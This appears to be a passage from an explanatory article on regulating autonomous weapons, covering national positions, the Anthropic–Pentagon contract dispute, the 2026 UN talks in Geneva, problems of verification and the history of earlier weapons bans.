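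The mission in the evacuated district would meet that test because its drones attack tanks, even though people are inside them. A drone that hunted infantry would fail it, and so would one that attacked supply vans, because a van becomes a military objective only through its use. Together, the two rules would exclude much of what drones now do in Ukraine.

American diplomats prefer to explain how existing law applies. At a September meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the American delegate asked for more work on this and for voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. In October, the United States proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

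Reasonable arguments support this approach. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. States can revise guidance more easily than a treaty when the technology changes. A ban might also stop a country from using a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than its artillery does. At the September meeting, Russia's delegate similarly said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

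Austria's delegate answered that without clear common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Existing law requires a commander to take feasible precautions, but it doesn't specify whether 40 minutes is acceptable and four hours is not. A treaty probably wouldn't specify such numbers either, but it could require a commander to set and record a limit that investigators could check.

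The two sides are closer on unpredictable weapons than they sound in their speeches. The December draft already forbade using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The sides mostly disagree about how predictable those effects must be. A ban on targeting people would be a much bigger change, because the law lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers with almost any lawful weapon.

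That ban would remove the hardest recognition task, which is telling fighting soldiers from civilians and from soldiers who have surrendered. In a town, the benefit to civilians could be large. At a front that most civilians have left, few of them would benefit, but wounded and surrendering soldiers would. An army facing an infantry assault would lose a defence that might keep working under jamming, and it might lay mines or fire artillery instead. A narrower ban covering only inhabited areas would restrict armies less, but it would leave soldiers elsewhere unprotected, and states would argue about when a village counts as empty.

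### What do the main military powers require?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires limits like those in the example. Autonomous weapons must complete their attacks within a period and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If they cannot, they must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must also approve most weapons that select their own targets, before formal development and again before use. The exceptions include some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The 2023 version appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published. The directive is department policy, not law, so the Pentagon can change it without anyone else's consent.

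Ukraine lets software fly a drone through the final part of an attack, but its stated position in late 2026 was still that a person must choose the target. The tests in Crimea, and the one near Bakhmut if the maker's account is true, suggest that this rule applies to normal operations but allows experiments. Ukraine was nevertheless among the countries that supported or were open to a new treaty protocol in November, according to LB.ua.

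Russia accepts the phrase "human control" but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Since Russia's V2U drone seems to have no link to an operator, Russian forces probably control it only through choices made before launch. Those choices are unknown. An officer might set a tight boundary and a short time limit, or enter only a direction and a list of objects.

China's position is deliberately ambiguous. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* quotes a French researcher saying that China supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described them as weapons that cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways people did not expect. The 12 drones would probably fall outside that description because they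 shut down at 14:40. China would give up little under such a ban, since few armies want a weapon they cannot stop.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also try to set limits. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It argues that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected to a private company deciding how the military may operate.

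After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026. The government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. The armed forces kept using Claude in the bombing campaign against Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

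Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached different results because the Pentagon had relied on two separate rules. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the Pentagon had punished the company for its public criticism and had misunderstood how its technology works. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would block tasks the military considered authorised and necessary.

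The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling doesn't exclude Claude from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

The Pentagon makes a serious argument that elected governments should set military policy. An army that relied on a supplier's software could also be in trouble if the supplier disabled a function during a war. But the supplier may know better than its customer where the software fails. Still, a contract can restrain an army only as long as the army needs that supplier, and the Pentagon can buy from others. The dispute also matters more for planning and target selection than for guiding small drones, which don't run on language models.

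### What did states agree in Geneva?

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group agreed on "elements" that a future instrument could contain. They include the definition, a requirement for human control and judgement, prohibitions on weapons that cannot comply with the law, and measures to reduce risks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text before they accepted it. The final text no longer refers to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability (the ability to reconstruct what a weapon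 did and why). France's delegate later said the group still had to settle how far a weapon may change its own mission settings and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.

Both gaps would matter in the case of the 12 drones. If their software could extend the 40 minutes after finding more tanks, the commander's time limit would do little to restrict them. If engineers updated the recognition program every week without a new review, the test results the officers read might not apply to the version in use.

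Support for negotiating rules on autonomous weapons has been growing. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states that called for negotiations in a joint statement in September 2025, and a year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour. On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. In 2024, 166 states supported an earlier resolution, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that it did not order treaty negotiations.

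The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners wanted them to complete a new protocol within a year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. About 100 states favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that Israel did too. LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*, reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits by dragging out the talks.

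The conference gave government experts a two-year mandate to draw up an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity.

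The mandate is some progress, because the experts now have a text to work from and a deadline. But the governments that blocked a binding treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028. Other governments could negotiate outside the convention and adopt a treaty by majority vote, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty would probably be stricter, but the states most likely to fight each other with autonomous weapons would probably not join it.

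### Could rivals check each other?

Arms-control inspectors can count missile silos from satellite pictures, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs a pilot's approval to attack. Drones that need approval and drones that don't can use the same camera, computer and explosive, and a software update can remove the approval step in minutes. Even a drone with a working radio link may choose its own targets.

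Inspectors could examine the software itself. A state might register a digital fingerprint of its approved program, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program. An inspector could then check whether a particular drone runs the approved version. But to know what that version does, the inspector would have to study it, and might find weaknesses that the enemy could use to jam or deceive the drones. The number of drones is a further problem. If 1 per cent of them ran a forbidden program, inspectors who checked 100 at random would miss it 37 per cent of the time, since

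$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The inspectors would have to check 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The owner could also install the forbidden program after the inspectors had left.

During a war, neither side would let enemy inspectors in, so most evidence of violations would come from wreckage and the pattern of attacks. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's code because its makers had not encrypted it, but a government that wanted to hide a violation would encrypt the code.

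Some limits are easier to check because a breach is visible. If two states agreed to keep autonomous weapons out of cities, a swarm that arrived over a city without any radio signals would at least raise strong suspicion of a breach. Physical parts are also easier to inspect than software. A battery that lasts 40 minutes or a mechanical timer in the fuse limits the weapon even if somebody changes the program.

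### What happened to earlier bans?

A government at war has a reason to respect a limit if

$$g < pL$$

where $g$ is what it would gain by breaking the limit, $L$ is what it would lose if the enemy broke the limit in return, and $p$ is the chance that the enemy would notice. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 50, the enemy must have more than a 20 per cent chance of noticing. The condition leaves out conscience and public opinion, which also restrain some governments, but it helps to explain why some earlier bans lasted and others failed.

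The history of poison gas offers evidence both for and against rival states keeping to limits on weapons. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles designed to spread it, yet both sides in the First World War used gas on a huge scale. After a new ban in 1925, the major powers in Europe built up large stocks but did not use them against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Each side would have noticed a gas attack at once and could have retaliated. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against enemies that could not respond with gas of their own.

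Rules for submarines collapsed, even though everybody could see the violations, because $g$ was too large. A 1936 agreement required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do so was easy to attack, so following the rule took away much of the submarine's military value. Germany soon abandoned the rule, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

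The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has lasted much better, partly because armies had other ways to disable soldiers and lost little by accepting it. The treaty on anti-personnel mines held among its members for years. But by early 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left it because they feared a Russian attack, though none of them was at war with Russia.

A rule that a person must approve every attack resembles the submarine rule. Under heavy jamming it would stop many attacks, so $g$ would be large, and $p$ would be small because the enemy could rarely prove a breach. The rule would probably not last long in a peer war. Limits on area and time are more likely to last, because armies have their own reasons to keep them. A drone that strays across a boundary or stays armed too long may attack the army's own troops, especially where both sides use similar vehicles.

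Even these limits could loosen step by step. If the enemy stops sending tanks and uses vans, 12 drones that attack only armour will come back with nothing to show for the mission. The commander may then allow them to attack any vehicle, and extend the search from 40 minutes to four hours. With the same invented traffic, and software that recognises 95 per cent of vehicles, the expected number of civilian vehicles flagged per mission would rise from 0.013 to

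$$0.05 \times 20 \times 4 \times 0.95 = 3.8$$

The drones would still have a boundary, a time limit and a target profile, and the commander would still have signed the order.
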